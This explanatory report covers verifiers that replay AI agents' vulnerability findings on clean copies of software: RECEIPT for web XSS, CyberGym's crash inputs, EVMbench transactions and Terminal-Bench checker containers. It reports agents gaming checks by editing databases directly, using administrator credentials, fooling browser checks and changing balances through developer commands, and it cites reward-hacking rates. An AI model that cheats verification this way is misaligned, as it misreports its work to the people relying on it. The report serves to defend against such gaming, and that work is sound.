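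Lyu and colleagues call the verdict deterministic because RECEIPT follows the same procedure whenever the snapshot, threat model and submission are the same. The verdict doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the evidence. An attack that relies on exact timing could still succeed in one replay and fail in the next.

RECEIPT also records whether the script ran when the page loaded or only after the victim did something. This helps maintainers assess the flaw, since an attack that only needs the victim to open a link requires less cooperation than one that also needs several clicks.

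### Any program for the attacker, none for the victim

The attacker script may contain any code, because real attackers write their own programs and many attacks need more than a fixed list of requests. In the Docmost case, the script has to read the server's reply to the harmless upload before it can build the address for the victim. A verifier that allowed only requests written in advance would reject this real attack.

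RECEIPT instead limits what the script can reach. The script runs in a separate sandbox on the verification copy's private network and can send web requests to the site. It has no command line on the server and no access to the site's files or database, so a command to write a harmful note into the database fails.

Taking away access is a stronger approach than searching the script for forbidden commands, because an agent can write the same command in many ways and a search has to recognize all of them. Taking away access works however the agent writes the script, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the code.

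RECEIPT limits the victim in a different way because the victim is supposed to be an ordinary person using a browser. If the agent could submit a program for that browser, the program could call the sentinel directly, and the agent would again have injected script without finding a flaw. For the victim's side, the agent therefore submits a list of actions, such as clicking, filling in a field, selecting an option, scrolling or waiting, rather than code. Each action has a selector, a short expression that picks out an item on the page, such as a button. RECEIPT carries out the actions as ordinary user input.

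An agent can combine these actions freely, which allows for attacks in which the victim has to open a menu or submit a form. But RECEIPT will reject a real attack if it needs an action that isn't on the list. A human reviewer should also check the text that the victim types, because a user who types an attacker's code into a form may only be attacking themselves. The token gives some protection against this, since the agent writes the text before the token exists.

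Lyu and colleagues call the limits on the two halves of the submission "PoC constraints", where PoC stands for proof of concept.

### Why the administrator's password changes

In the verification environment, RECEIPT gives every prepared account above the attacker's role a new password that never appears in the exploration environment. The attacker script therefore can't log in as the administrator with a password that the agent learned during exploration. It starts with only the access that the threat model gives the attacker.

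RECEIPT limits the credentials that the attacker script starts with, but not the privileges it gains through the site. Suppose a site doesn't check who is allowed to change account roles, so an ordinary user can become an administrator. An attacker could use this flaw to get administrator rights and then add a harmful script through an administrator-only feature. RECEIPT would accept this attack because the attacker script can take both steps during the replay, starting from an ordinary account. A simpler rule that forbade the attacker script from using any administrator feature would reject some serious flaws, including this one.

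RECEIPT also protects the victim's identity. It handles the victim's login itself, using credentials that the attacker script never receives. It also removes passwords and login tokens from the submitted address before the browser opens it. Without this step, an agent could write an address that logged the victim's browser in to the attacker's account. The replay would then appear to show an attack on another user when the attacker had attacked only their own account. Lyu and colleagues call these measures role separation.

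Many sites give users a login token signed with a secret key, and an agent with a command line may be able to read that key during exploration. If both copies of a site used the same key, the attacker script could create a valid administrator token without knowing the new password. A similar verifier should therefore change signing keys and other reusable secrets between copies, as well as passwords.

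### What an acceptance certifies

When RECEIPT accepts a submission, it certifies that an attacker in the declared role put code into a clean copy of the site through its web interface, and that the code ran in the declared victim's browser. The sentinel shows only that the code ran, and the limits on the replay establish the rest. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, every accepted finding was real, but RECEIPT recovered the known flaw in only 36% of the targets that had one.

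Maintainers receive the proof of concept with the finding and can replay it themselves. A reviewer can then spend time judging how serious the flaw is instead of checking whether it exists. GitHub Security Lab verified another Docmost flaw by hand after an AI agent helped find it. In that case, the wiki served an uploaded file as a web page even though the file had an image extension. Manual checking is practical for a few findings but becomes a burden when an agent produces many claims, most of which may be false.

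Whether an acceptance is correct depends on the operator choosing the right roles. If the operator picks an attacker whom the project trusts to write HTML, RECEIPT can accept a permitted feature as a vulnerability. Lyu and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding roles that a project's documentation says are trusted to add HTML.

This choice isn't always obvious. XSS threat models usually treat administrators as trusted, but in two of the findings that Lyu and colleagues list, the attacker is an administrator. A flaw in the subscription tracker Wallos let an administrator attack another administrator through the notification settings. A flaw in the audiobook server audiobookshelf let an administrator attack an ordinary user through a podcast description. The Wallos maintainers patched the flaw and the audiobookshelf maintainers acknowledged theirs, which suggests that neither team dismissed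 the attack as something administrators are allowed to do. An operator who trusted all administrators by default would have excluded both findings.

The snapshot also has to match a normal installation. If it contains a leftover test page or debugging option, RECEIPT may confirm a flaw that real sites don't have. Repeating the replay won't reveal the mistake, because every replay starts from the same snapshot. A real site may also have defences that the snapshot lacks, such as a firewall that blocks suspicious web requests. Lyu and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether such a defence would stop the attack at a particular site.

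### Proposed signals for other web flaws

Lyu and colleagues suggest that similar verifiers could confirm other kinds of web vulnerability, but they haven't tested this. For each kind, the designer would have to define what the attacker controls, what the victim or server does in response, and which observable signal counts as success. The table lists their three examples, with each vulnerability's rank on MITRE's 2025 list.

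| Flaw | Rank | What the attacker can do | Proposed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2 | Make input run as part of a database command | A telling delay, or a connection from the database to an outside address |
| Path traversal | 6 | Reach files outside the permitted folder | The contents of a planted file that holds an unguessable token |
| Server-side request forgery | 22 | Make the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses | A request that arrives at a listener the verifier controls |

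None of these attacks needs a victim's browser, so the verifier would have to show that the server or database produced the signal. This could be difficult for server-side request forgery, because an attacker script that could reach the listener directly could send the web request itself, without exploiting any flaw. The designer would have to block that connection or reliably identify the sender. The same problem arises when a database connection serves as the signal for SQL injection.

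Delays are easier to misread. A busy server may respond slowly whether or not the attack worked, so one slow response would be weak evidence. A verifier could request delays of several random lengths and check whether the response times match. For path traversal, the verifier would have to put a new token in the file for each replay, since an agent with a command line could read any file in the exploration environment.

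The Docmost attack used path traversal to reach the uploaded SVG, but RECEIPT confirmed it only because the SVG then ran a script in the victim's browser. If the same flaw had exposed a private document without running a script, the sentinel would have recorded nothing. The current prototype also needs a version of Chromium that it can control through developer tools, which rules out browsers built into mobile apps and targets that disable debugging.

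## What each safeguard in the web-security verifier contributed

Lyu and colleagues tested RECEIPT on 95 targets, each a specific version of an open-source web application. When a test needed an agent to search for flaws, they used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent got the same instructions each time and no hint of where a flaw might be, with a limit of $20 and five hours per target.

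Fifty of the targets were the latest releases of their applications. Nobody knows how many XSS flaws these releases contain, so the researchers could use them to measure what share of the agent's reports were real, but not what share of the flaws it missed. The other 45 targets, from 34 applications, were older versions with an XSS flaw that the maintainers had since fixed. Each of these flaws is in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the researchers could check whether the agent had found it.

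To keep the agent from seeing the answers, the evaluation used only flaws published after the model's training data ended in August 2025. The agent received the last version of the code before the fix, without the later project history, CVE numbers or text of security notices. It had no outside internet access.

### Thirty reports, thirty real flaws

Lyu and colleagues used the 50 current releases to compare RECEIPT with the same agent judging its own work, and with three scanners that test a website without seeing its source code. One of these scanners, YuraScanner, uses a language model to operate the site. A report counted as real only if the attacker's script ran in the victim's browser under the intended roles.

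| Approach | Applications it could explore | Reports | Real flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP | 31 of 50 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| YuraScanner | 26 of 50 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Black Widow | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Claude Code, judging itself | 50 of 50 | 27 | 10 | 37% |
| Claude Code with RECEIPT | 50 of 50 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

In most of its 17 false reports, the self-judging agent mistook code that appeared in a page for code that had run. Four of its ten real findings worked as written, and the researchers had to repair the other six by hand. RECEIPT's 30 findings all came with a proof of concept that had already worked on a clean copy. Of these flaws, 24 were new and six were known but still unpatched. Maintainers had acknowledged 12 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared.

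The scanner results mostly reflect how well the scanners explored, since they often got no further than a login or startup page. Other scanners might have done better. Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *SpiderSapien*, ran seven scanners for eight hours each on nine web applications. ZAP found no XSS flaws there either, and YuraScanner found 24, all in one online shop application. The team's own scanner, SpiderSapien, found 32 across seven applications. The comparison with the self-judging agent is more useful for assessing the verifier, because the agent, the model and the budget stayed the same.

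### Adding the safeguards one at a time

An ablation is an experiment that compares versions of a system with some parts missing. Lyu and colleagues ran one on 27 of the 50 current applications. They started with the agent judging itself, then added RECEIPT's safeguards one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The number of false reports below is the total number of reports minus the number of real ones.

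| Setup | Reports | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| + A browser must detect the script | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| + Each attempt runs on a fresh copy of the site | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| + Limits on what the submission can do | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| + Separate attacker and victim roles (full RECEIPT) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

When the researchers added a browser check, real findings doubled but false reports rose about seventeenfold, so precision fell to 9%. The check is better evidence than the agent's opinion, and it stopped the agent from passing by mistaking displayed text for a running script. But the agent now had to make a script run, and because it had a command line on the server, it often did so by changing the database or files directly.

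XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, had similar trouble with its own browser check. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes three flaws that let the company's agents fool the check. It did not verify what kind of address it was opening, ran with the same-origin policy switched off, and accepted a fixed message in the browser's log as proof.

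The fresh copy of the site removed 47 false reports, more than any other step. But 54 remained alongside 13 real findings, so precision was only 19%. At this stage, a submission could still run its own code in the victim's browser or act as an administrator, and both tricks work on a clean site. This row is the closest the experiment comes to testing clean replay alone.

Leftover state can also cause false reports without any cheating. Arachni, another scanner in Olsson and colleagues' comparison, uses the same test code everywhere. Once one stored copy runs, everything Arachni tests afterwards looks vulnerable. On one application, only three of its ten reports were valid.

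Restricting the attacker to web requests and the victim to ordinary browser actions removed another 36 false reports. Separating the roles removed the last 18. XBOW also needed a simple version of role separation. Dolan-Gavitt advises changing an application's default passwords before testing it, because otherwise many apparent successes come from an agent logging in as the administrator.

The number of false reports each safeguard removed is a better guide to its contribution than the change in precision, which depends on how many false reports the other safeguards have left. Role separation produced the largest gain in precision, from 44% to 100%, but it removed 18 false reports, the fewest of the three steps that reduced them. If those 18 had been removed right after the browser check, precision would have risen from 9% to 11%.

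The number of real findings rose from 5 to 10, 13 and then 14 as the rules became stricter. Filtering a fixed set of reports could not have produced this increase. Lyu and colleagues explain that the self-judging agent often convinced itself that it had found a flaw and stopped before it reached a real one. When an independent check rejects a claim, the agent has a reason to keep looking. The same explanation may apply to the later steps, where accepting a fake finding could also have ended or disrupted the search for a real one, but the ablation doesn't test this.

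### One order, one set of runs, one model

Lyu and colleagues added the safeguards in only one order. Suppose a submission logs in as an administrator and also runs its own code in the victim's browser. The limits on submissions, which were added before role separation, get the credit for stopping it, although role separation might have stopped it too. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) notes the same problem in investment analysis. When analysts divide a portfolio's return among the decisions behind it by adding the decisions one at a time, the credit each decision receives depends on the order.

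A fairer test would remove one safeguard at a time from the full verifier, keeping the browser check throughout. The table already covers RECEIPT without role separation, but it lacks a setup without the fresh copy and one without the limits on submissions. The fresh copy probably matters even with everything else in place. Without it, an agent could delete the site's filter from the source code and then attack the weakened site through ordinary web requests from an ordinary user's account. Neither the limits on submissions nor the separate roles would prevent that.

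Each row also comes from new agent runs, not from one set of reports judged under five sets of rules, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times, with no changes, on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and chance should matter more with only 27 targets. Resetting the website doesn't remove this variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one model on the same task, from an identical starting state, scored between 0 and 0.679. Searches for XSS vary too. When Olsson and colleagues reran YuraScanner, it found 11 flaws in the online shop instead of 24, and only eight appeared in both runs.

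The difference between 13 and 14 real findings therefore means very little. The drop in false reports from 101 to zero is much more convincing, because it is large and each step blocks a kind of cheating the researchers had seen. Repeating the experiment would have helped and been fairly cheap. At 20 dollars per target, model use costs at most 540 dollars per row, or 2,700 dollars for all five.

The results also come from a single model, and exploit rates vary between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8, concludes that the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models no longer occurs in recent ones. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, which attributed most of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench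 Pro to retrieved fixes. The two studies used different tasks, though, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

With a more honest model, the browser check alone might have scored far better than 9%, and using a fresh copy would have removed less. A more inventive model might find a way past the full verifier that Opus 4.6 missed.

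### How much thirty correct findings can prove

RECEIPT made no errors in 30 acceptances, but its true error rate may still be above zero. Suppose a share *π* of all acceptances are false, and errors occur independently. The chance of seeing none in *n* acceptances is then (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find the highest error rate that remains plausible after a run with no errors. For a 95% one-sided bound, they set the chance equal to 5%:

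(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper bound on the false-acceptance rate is about 9.5% for the 30 findings and about 19% for the 14 findings in the last row of the ablation. If almost one acceptance in ten were false, a run of 30 correct ones would still happen about 5% of the time. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 acceptances without an error. The textbook margin of error would be zero here, which is one reason *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small samples.

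RECEIPT also confirmed at least one flaw in 22 of the targets with known flaws, again with no false acceptances. Counting one finding per target brings the total to 52 and lowers the bound to about 5.6%. The total excludes the 14 findings from the ablation because they come from applications already in the group of 50.

These bounds are too optimistic if errors tend to occur together. Several findings may come from one application, and a single mistake in its setup could make them all false. The researchers also checked the findings by hand under the roles they had assigned themselves, so they could have repeated a mistake about whom an application trusts. XBOW has had such false positives, and Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage programs that deliberately let users read any file on the server. The maintainers' acknowledgement of 12 flaws is valuable because they are outside the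 team and know what their software is meant to allow.

### Two explanations for a missed flaw

RECEIPT confirmed a real flaw in 22 of the 45 targets with known flaws, a detection rate of 49%. In 16 of the 45 (36%), it confirmed the flaw named in the CVE entry. In another six, it confirmed only a different real flaw. It confirmed nothing in the remaining 23.

Lyu and colleagues attribute these 23 misses to exploration. The agent either didn't find the vulnerable code or identified a plausible problem but failed to build a proof of concept that RECEIPT accepted. In the second case, the agent may never have written a working attack, or it may have written one that the verifier wrongly rejected, for example because the victim had to take an action that isn't on RECEIPT's list. The paper doesn't separate these two possibilities, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

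The agent may well have caused most of the misses. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 published web flaws and found that they often ran exploit code without triggering the flaw. Those agents were reproducing flaws that someone had already described, whereas the agent in RECEIPT's test had to find flaws itself.

But the recovery rate can't settle the matter. Let *e* be the share of labelled flaws for which the agent builds a working attack, and let *f* be the share of those flaws that the verifier still refuses after all retries. Then

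recovery = e × (1 − f).

If the verifier rejected no working attacks (*f* = 0), a recovery rate of 36% means that the agent built working attacks for 36% of the flaws (*e*). If the verifier rejected a fifth of the working attacks, the agent must have built them for 44% of the flaws, and if it rejected half, for 71%. An operator would respond to these cases differently, since a better agent helps most when *e* is low and a more permissive verifier helps most when *f* is high.

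The ablation is slightly reassuring because the number of real findings didn't fall as Lyu and colleagues added restrictions. But each row used new runs, so a rule could have rejected two real attacks while the agent found two others, without changing the total.

Requiring stricter evidence tends to exclude some real findings, as Dolan-Gavitt illustrates with flaws that let an attacker read any file on a server. A verifier can require one web request that returns a particular well-known file, which lets through more false claims. It can instead require a program that returns whichever file the verifier specifies, which is harder to fake but makes the verifier miss more real flaws.

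### Replaying attacks that are known to work

The missing test would leave out the agent and give RECEIPT attacks already known to be real. Benchmark designers, including those of *TerminalWorld*, often run a similar test with reference solutions. In *ContractBench* (2026), all 33 reference solutions passed in each of ten variations, 330 runs in total. *Gaia2* (2026) goes further by altering known-good solutions, keeping some correct and breaking others, and comparing the verdicts.

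This kind of check can change how a failure should be interpreted. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had solved honestly. In 14 of them, the task author's solution failed too. Judged by the scores alone, those tasks would have seemed too hard for the agents.

For RECEIPT, the test could use the same 45 known flaws:

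1. Find or write a working attack for each flaw, and confirm in an ordinary browser that it works on the vulnerable version.
2. Convert the attack into RECEIPT's three-part format without changing what the attacker and victim do. If the format can't express the attack, count it as a false rejection.
3. Replay each attack several times on a clean copy of the vulnerable version. The share of attacks that RECEIPT refuses is the false rejection rate.
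4. Replay the same attacks on the fixed version, where RECEIPT should refuse them. An acceptance could mean that the fix is incomplete or that the verifier has made a mistake.

AI agents could write many of the attacks. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, used agents to reproduce 428 of 841 published vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.77 each. People would still have to write attacks for the flaws the agents couldn't reproduce, because leaving those out would bias the test towards simple attacks, which are probably the ones RECEIPT's format handles best.

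The agent has already produced accepted attacks for 16 of the 45 flaws, so attacks on the other 29 would be the most informative. If RECEIPT accepted all 45 attacks, the 95% upper bound on its false rejection rate would be about 6.4%, again assuming independence. It would then be clear that the agent caused most of the misses.

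## Crashing inputs and blockchain transactions as replayable evidence

For one large class of security flaws, researchers already have thousands of working attacks, along with copies of the software from before and after each fix. Many come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns this archive into a benchmark for AI agents, with 1,507 flaws in 188 projects.

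Most of these flaws are memory-safety bugs. C and C++ programs manage their own memory, and the languages do little to stop them from reading or writing outside the space they have set aside. A buffer overflow happens when a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, and a use-after-free happens when it keeps using a block it has already released. An attacker who controls the data involved may be able to read secrets or take over the program. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory-safety bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

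Memory errors often have no visible effect. A program may read one byte too many and keep running. A sanitizer makes such errors visible by adding checks to the program at compile time. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts off-limits zones around blocks of memory. If the program reads or writes in one of these zones, the sanitizer stops it and prints a report with the type of error and its location in the code. A verifier can then look for that report instead of judging the agent's explanation.

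### A file instead of a program

In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives the source code of the vulnerable version and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must produce a single input file that triggers the flaw. A script sends the file to a separate container, which runs the vulnerable program on it and returns the output. The agent can then revise the file and try again.

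One task concerned GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. According to the task description, the code for an animation format called MNG didn't check that a certain block of data was at least five bytes long. The agent found the code and made a tiny MNG file with that block empty, but the program ran normally. The agent then put one byte in the block, and AddressSanitizer reported that the program had read past the end of its memory.

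Only the file went to the verifier, while the viewing tool and everything else the agent changed stayed in its workspace. Such files are often small; half of CyberGym's reference inputs are no longer than 259 bytes. RECEIPT, by contrast, has to accept a program as the attacker's half of a submission and limit what the program can reach. An image file needs fewer limits because it can't log in as an administrator or edit a database.

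However, some input files are programs, since CyberGym includes PHP, Lua and other software that runs scripts. A memory-safety bug can also let an input file take control of the program, including the part that reports the result. Stopping the program at the first illegal memory access reduces this risk, but the operator should still run the file in a container and record the verdict outside it.

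### The same file on two versions

A crash doesn't show that the agent found the flaw in the description, since a large program may have several. Wang and colleagues therefore run each file on two versions of the program, one from just before the official patch and one from just after. The verifier accepts the file *a* only if

crash(before, *a*) = yes and crash(after, *a*) = no.

The two runs have four possible outcomes:

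| Before the patch | After the patch | Verdict | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Accept | The crash depends on code that the patch changed, so the file probably triggers the intended flaw |
| Crash | Crash | Refuse | The file triggers a different flaw, or the patch didn't fully fix the intended one |
| No crash | No crash | Refuse | The file triggers nothing that the sanitizer detects, although the flaw may still exist |
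| No crash | Crash | Refuse | The patch introduced or exposed another flaw, or the crash is unreliable |

To find the right patch, CyberGym searched a day's code changes for the first version that no longer crashed on OSS-Fuzz's own input. It then reran that input on the versions before and after the patch to confirm the difference. RECEIPT lacks this check on known attacks. The check is easier for CyberGym because every reference attack is already a file in the required format.

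Even an accepted input may not demonstrate the patched flaw. Suppose a patch makes a program reject malformed images as soon as it opens them. A malformed image that used to trigger an unrelated bug later in the program would no longer cause a crash, so the verifier would accept it. An input that causes a crash only some of the time could also be accepted by chance, if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Comparing the two sanitizer reports with the description would help catch both errors.

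Normally, the agent is told to stop once the vulnerable version crashes, and it doesn't learn what happens on the patched version. It may therefore stop after triggering the wrong flaw. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 generated files that crashed patched versions of 60 projects.

When the researchers tried all 759 of these rejected files on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. The verifier correctly rejected these files because they did not reproduce the described flaws, but an operator looking for any new flaw would have wanted to keep them.

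In 18 other cases, the official patch was incomplete. The researchers found these by looking for crashes on the patched version that resembled the reference crash on the vulnerable version, then checking the causes by hand. One case was in GDAL, a program that converts map data. Its maintainers needed three code changes to fix a flaw in how it handled corrupted JPEG images, but the benchmark treated the first change as the complete fix. An agent's file still crashed GDAL at the same place after that change, so it was wrongly rejected even though it demonstrated the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues corrected the benchmark by moving the "after" version in all 18 cases to the first version with a full fix.

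Neither run can show whether the agent worked out the attack or remembered it. To look for signs of memory, the researchers compared flaws published before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for the four models with enough data. But GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. With only 142 newer flaws, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

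### What a reproducible crash leaves open

OSS-Fuzz rarely tests a finished product. It runs on software called ClusterFuzz, whose *Glossary* defines a "fuzz target" as a function or program that takes a string of bytes and does something interesting with it. Developers often write a fuzz target just to feed those bytes into one part of a library. A crash shows that the code mishandles the input, but not that an attacker could get the same input to that code in a product people use.

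The agent's MNG file could crash the test program without endangering a photo website that uses GraphicsMagick. The site might accept only JPEG files, or its operator might have installed a version without MNG support. To find out whether the site is vulnerable, someone would have to submit the file through its upload form, starting with an ordinary user's access. RECEIPT performs this kind of test for web flaws.

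The two-version test also can't determine how much damage a flaw allows. Wang and colleagues leave exploitation, which means using a flaw to gain something such as control of the program, to future work. They also ran agents on 431 current projects without describing any flaw in advance. This search and the nine flaws from the rejected files gave them a total of 34 new vulnerabilities. Of these, 13 were attempts to use an empty memory address and 11 were stack overflows, mostly caused by a program calling itself too many times. ClusterFuzz lists both types separately from its examples of security vulnerabilities. They can still matter if an attacker can use them to shut down an important service, but it would be misleading to count all 34 as equally serious.

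New flaws have no patched version to compare against. In the open search, GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct vulnerabilities by hand. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes, which led to 7 distinct vulnerabilities. A sanitizer can confirm each crash automatically, but someone still has to work out which crashes share a cause.

### Crashes that do not recur

Fuzzing services have dealt for years with crashes that don't reproduce reliably. ClusterFuzz calls a crash reliably reproducible if the program consistently crashes in the same way on the same input. To judge whether two crashes are the same, it compares signatures made from the list of functions that were running when the program crashed.

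According to ClusterFuzz's *Fixing a bug*, the service doesn't treat an input as important if it doesn't reliably reproduce the crash. However, if a crash happens very often, ClusterFuzz reports it even without a reliable input. If it later finds a reliable input for the same crash, it opens a new report and deletes the old one.

Developers who receive an unreliable report can wait a few days for a better input or run the existing one repeatedly. *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, a guide for developers of Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, suggests 100 runs for minor unreliability. It also suggests replaying the fuzzer's whole collection of saved inputs, which may take up to an hour to produce a crash.

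If none of this works, ClusterFuzz recommends making a fix based on the crash report and checking whether the crashes stop. It closes a reported bug after two weeks without a crash, and an unreproducible case with no bug report after one week. A closed case therefore doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, since a rare crash could easily go a week without recurring.

Syzbot, the automated service for syzkaller, a tool for fuzzing operating-system kernels, reports crashes to developers even when it can't produce a program that repeats them. When it does provide one, it has already used that program to trigger the crash on a freshly booted machine. According to the documentation, a real crash may not recur because it depended on the order of two operations, on state the kernel had built up, or on a number in the input that happened to match an object that existed at the time.

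A strict rule does relatively little harm to a fuzzing service because its machines keep running and will often find the same bug again. An AI agent may spend hours on an attack and never return to it, so an operator who discards the attack after one failed replay could lose a real finding. It is better to put the attack in a separate queue for repeated runs and human review.

### When earlier inputs cause the crash

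Restarting a program for every input is slow, so many fuzzers send thousands of inputs to the same running process. According to AFL++'s *README.persistent mode*, part of the manual for a widely used fuzzer, this is 10 to 20 times as fast. The method works properly only if the program resets itself completely between inputs. Otherwise, the fuzzer may save only the last input before a crash, without the earlier ones that made the crash possible.

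In *dealing with 'stateful' fuzzing*, Julien (2017) describes this problem in Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks. His fuzzer found crashes that he couldn't reproduce from the saved input. When he made the program reset its state after every input, the crashes disappeared, and testing became about ten times slower.

Julien then recorded all the inputs that the process had received and replayed them in order from the clean state *s_0*. The process crashed on the fourth input every time. The crash depended on changes that the first three inputs had made, so running the fourth alone on *s_0* did not cause it.

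The crash turned out to come from a bug in Julien's test code, but he had good reason to investigate it. Suricata has to remember earlier network packets, for example to reassemble a message that arrived in pieces, and an attacker can also send a series of packets. If the bug had been in Suricata itself, resetting the program between inputs would have hidden a real vulnerability.

The verifier should check whether an attacker could create the earlier state. If the state comes only from a mistake in the test program or a change the agent made from its own command line, the verifier should reject the crash. If it comes from packets that an outsider can send, the submission should include those packets so that the verifier can replay the whole sequence against a fresh copy of the program.

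Someone has to record the sequence of inputs during exploration, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. Michal Zalewski, who created the original AFL fuzzer, warned Julien that a fuzzer that doesn't know where the sequence began would have to store a huge amount of history. AFL++'s *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* suggests restarting the process after a small number of inputs, such as 100, and recording that many. Zalewski also recommended having the test program split one file into several packets, which would let a sequence fit CyberGym's single-file rule.

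### A sequence of transactions on a blockchain

On a blockchain, the evidence of an attack is usually a sequence of transactions. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that may hold large amounts of money. People use it by sending transactions that each specify a contract, a function to run and the values to give it. In an attack, one transaction may borrow money, the next may change a price, and a third may withdraw more than the attacker put in.

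OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. It contains 117 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits and has separate tests for finding, repairing and exploiting them. In the exploit test, the agent tries to steal funds from contracts on a local blockchain, with no real money involved.

According to OpenAI, the grader replays the agent's transactions in order in a "grading container" and checks their effects on the blockchain. The blockchain is a clean local one rather than a copy of the public Ethereum network. This is consistent with clean replay, although the announcement doesn't specify whether the grader starts another fresh blockchain after the agent finishes.

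The transactions play the same part as Julien's recorded inputs, but they are easier to replay. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, explain that the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs the contracts, processes one transaction at a time. From the same starting state, the same sequence always gives the same result. If the submission consists of transactions *x_1* to *x_n*, then each new state is

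*s_i* = F(*s_(i−1)*, *x_i*),

where F stands for the rules of the virtual machine. The grader compares the balances in the final state *s_n* with those in *s_0*. It awards partial credit according to the share of the target funds that the agent took.

A local test blockchain typically has developer commands, some of which can change an account's balance directly. An agent that used one would be doing the same thing as the agent that wrote a harmful note straight into a website's database. Replaying only ordinary transactions would not reproduce such a change. OpenAI also restricts "unsafe RPC methods", meaning certain commands an agent can send to the software running the blockchain, but the announcement doesn't name them. Its team also tried to cheat its own graders and fixed the weaknesses it found.

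The contract owner's private key needs the same protection as a website's administrator password, because a withdrawal signed with it would replay successfully even if the contract had no flaw.

This kind of replay doesn't cover some real attacks. OpenAI excludes attacks that depend on precise timing, and EVMbench can't test attacks that involve several blockchains. A test network also has no other users. On a public network, someone else's transaction might arrive between two of the attacker's and spoil the attack, or create an opportunity that doesn't exist in the test.

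Peng and colleagues, who have ties to the security firm BlockSec, made the starting state more realistic. They collected 22 attacks that had caused real losses and copied the public blockchain as it stood one block before each attack. This largely answers the question CyberGym leaves open, because the snapshot contains the contract people were using, with its actual settings and funds. An agent succeeded only if replaying its transactions left the attacker with a net profit.

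None of the five agents succeeded on any of the 22 incidents (0 out of 110). The agents' own limits probably explain most of the failures, since they spent most of their time reading code and checking the blockchain without settling on an attack. The researchers had also selected attacks that could be reproduced in isolation. These results date from February and March 2026, and newer models may do better.

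A profit rule would reject an attack that permanently froze other people's money without earning the attacker anything, and it could accept an ordinary trade that profited from a price difference between two exchanges. Checking how much money left the vulnerable contract, as EVMbench does, excludes the ordinary trade but still misses the frozen funds.

An agent's score can vary even when its exploits replay exactly. OpenAI reports 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex on EVMbench's exploit test. Peng and colleagues checked balances the same way and used the same agent software, but the model scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. Random variation between runs or differences in how the teams set up the model could explain the gap.

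## Terminal tasks: deciding which files may reach the checker

Command-line work has no standard form, unlike a crashing input, which fits in one file, or an attack on a smart contract, which is a list of transactions. A task in *Terminal-Bench* (2026) may call for a repaired program, a trained model, a configured server or a report. Before anyone can replay this work on a clean machine, someone has to decide which files on the agent's machine make up the submission. The list has to include every file an honest solution needs, but any extra files can let the agent's tampering through.

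Zeng and colleagues made the most direct measurement of what separating the checker achieves. They moved the checker for ordinary terminal tasks into its own container and had three strong models attack the tasks before and after.

### Deriving the list from a reference solution

Zeng and colleagues generate the output specification automatically by running the task's reference solution in a throwaway container. Their program then compares the container's files with the original image, which serves as the task's clean snapshot. The candidates for the specification are any files the solution added or changed and any paths that appear in the tests. The program then filters out temporary files and installed software.

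The first list is deliberately broad. It normally covers the whole working directory, `/app/`, and selected paths outside it, because an honest agent's correct solution may use files that the reference solution doesn't have.

The verification container starts from the original image with the tests added, not from the container where the reference solution ran. The reference solution's container already has the right answer in it, so an agent that submitted nothing could pass there. It also has any packages the reference solution installed, which could hide a submission's missing dependencies.

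Finally, a model that can consult the reference solution attempts the converted task. If it fails, the researchers drop the task.

Terminal-Bench adopted separate containers in version 3.0, whose first release has 74 tasks. The files passed to the checker include database snapshots, trained models, engineering drawings and musical scores. The benchmark's operators save these files after each run. If they later correct a faulty test, they can regrade old submissions without paying for new agent runs.

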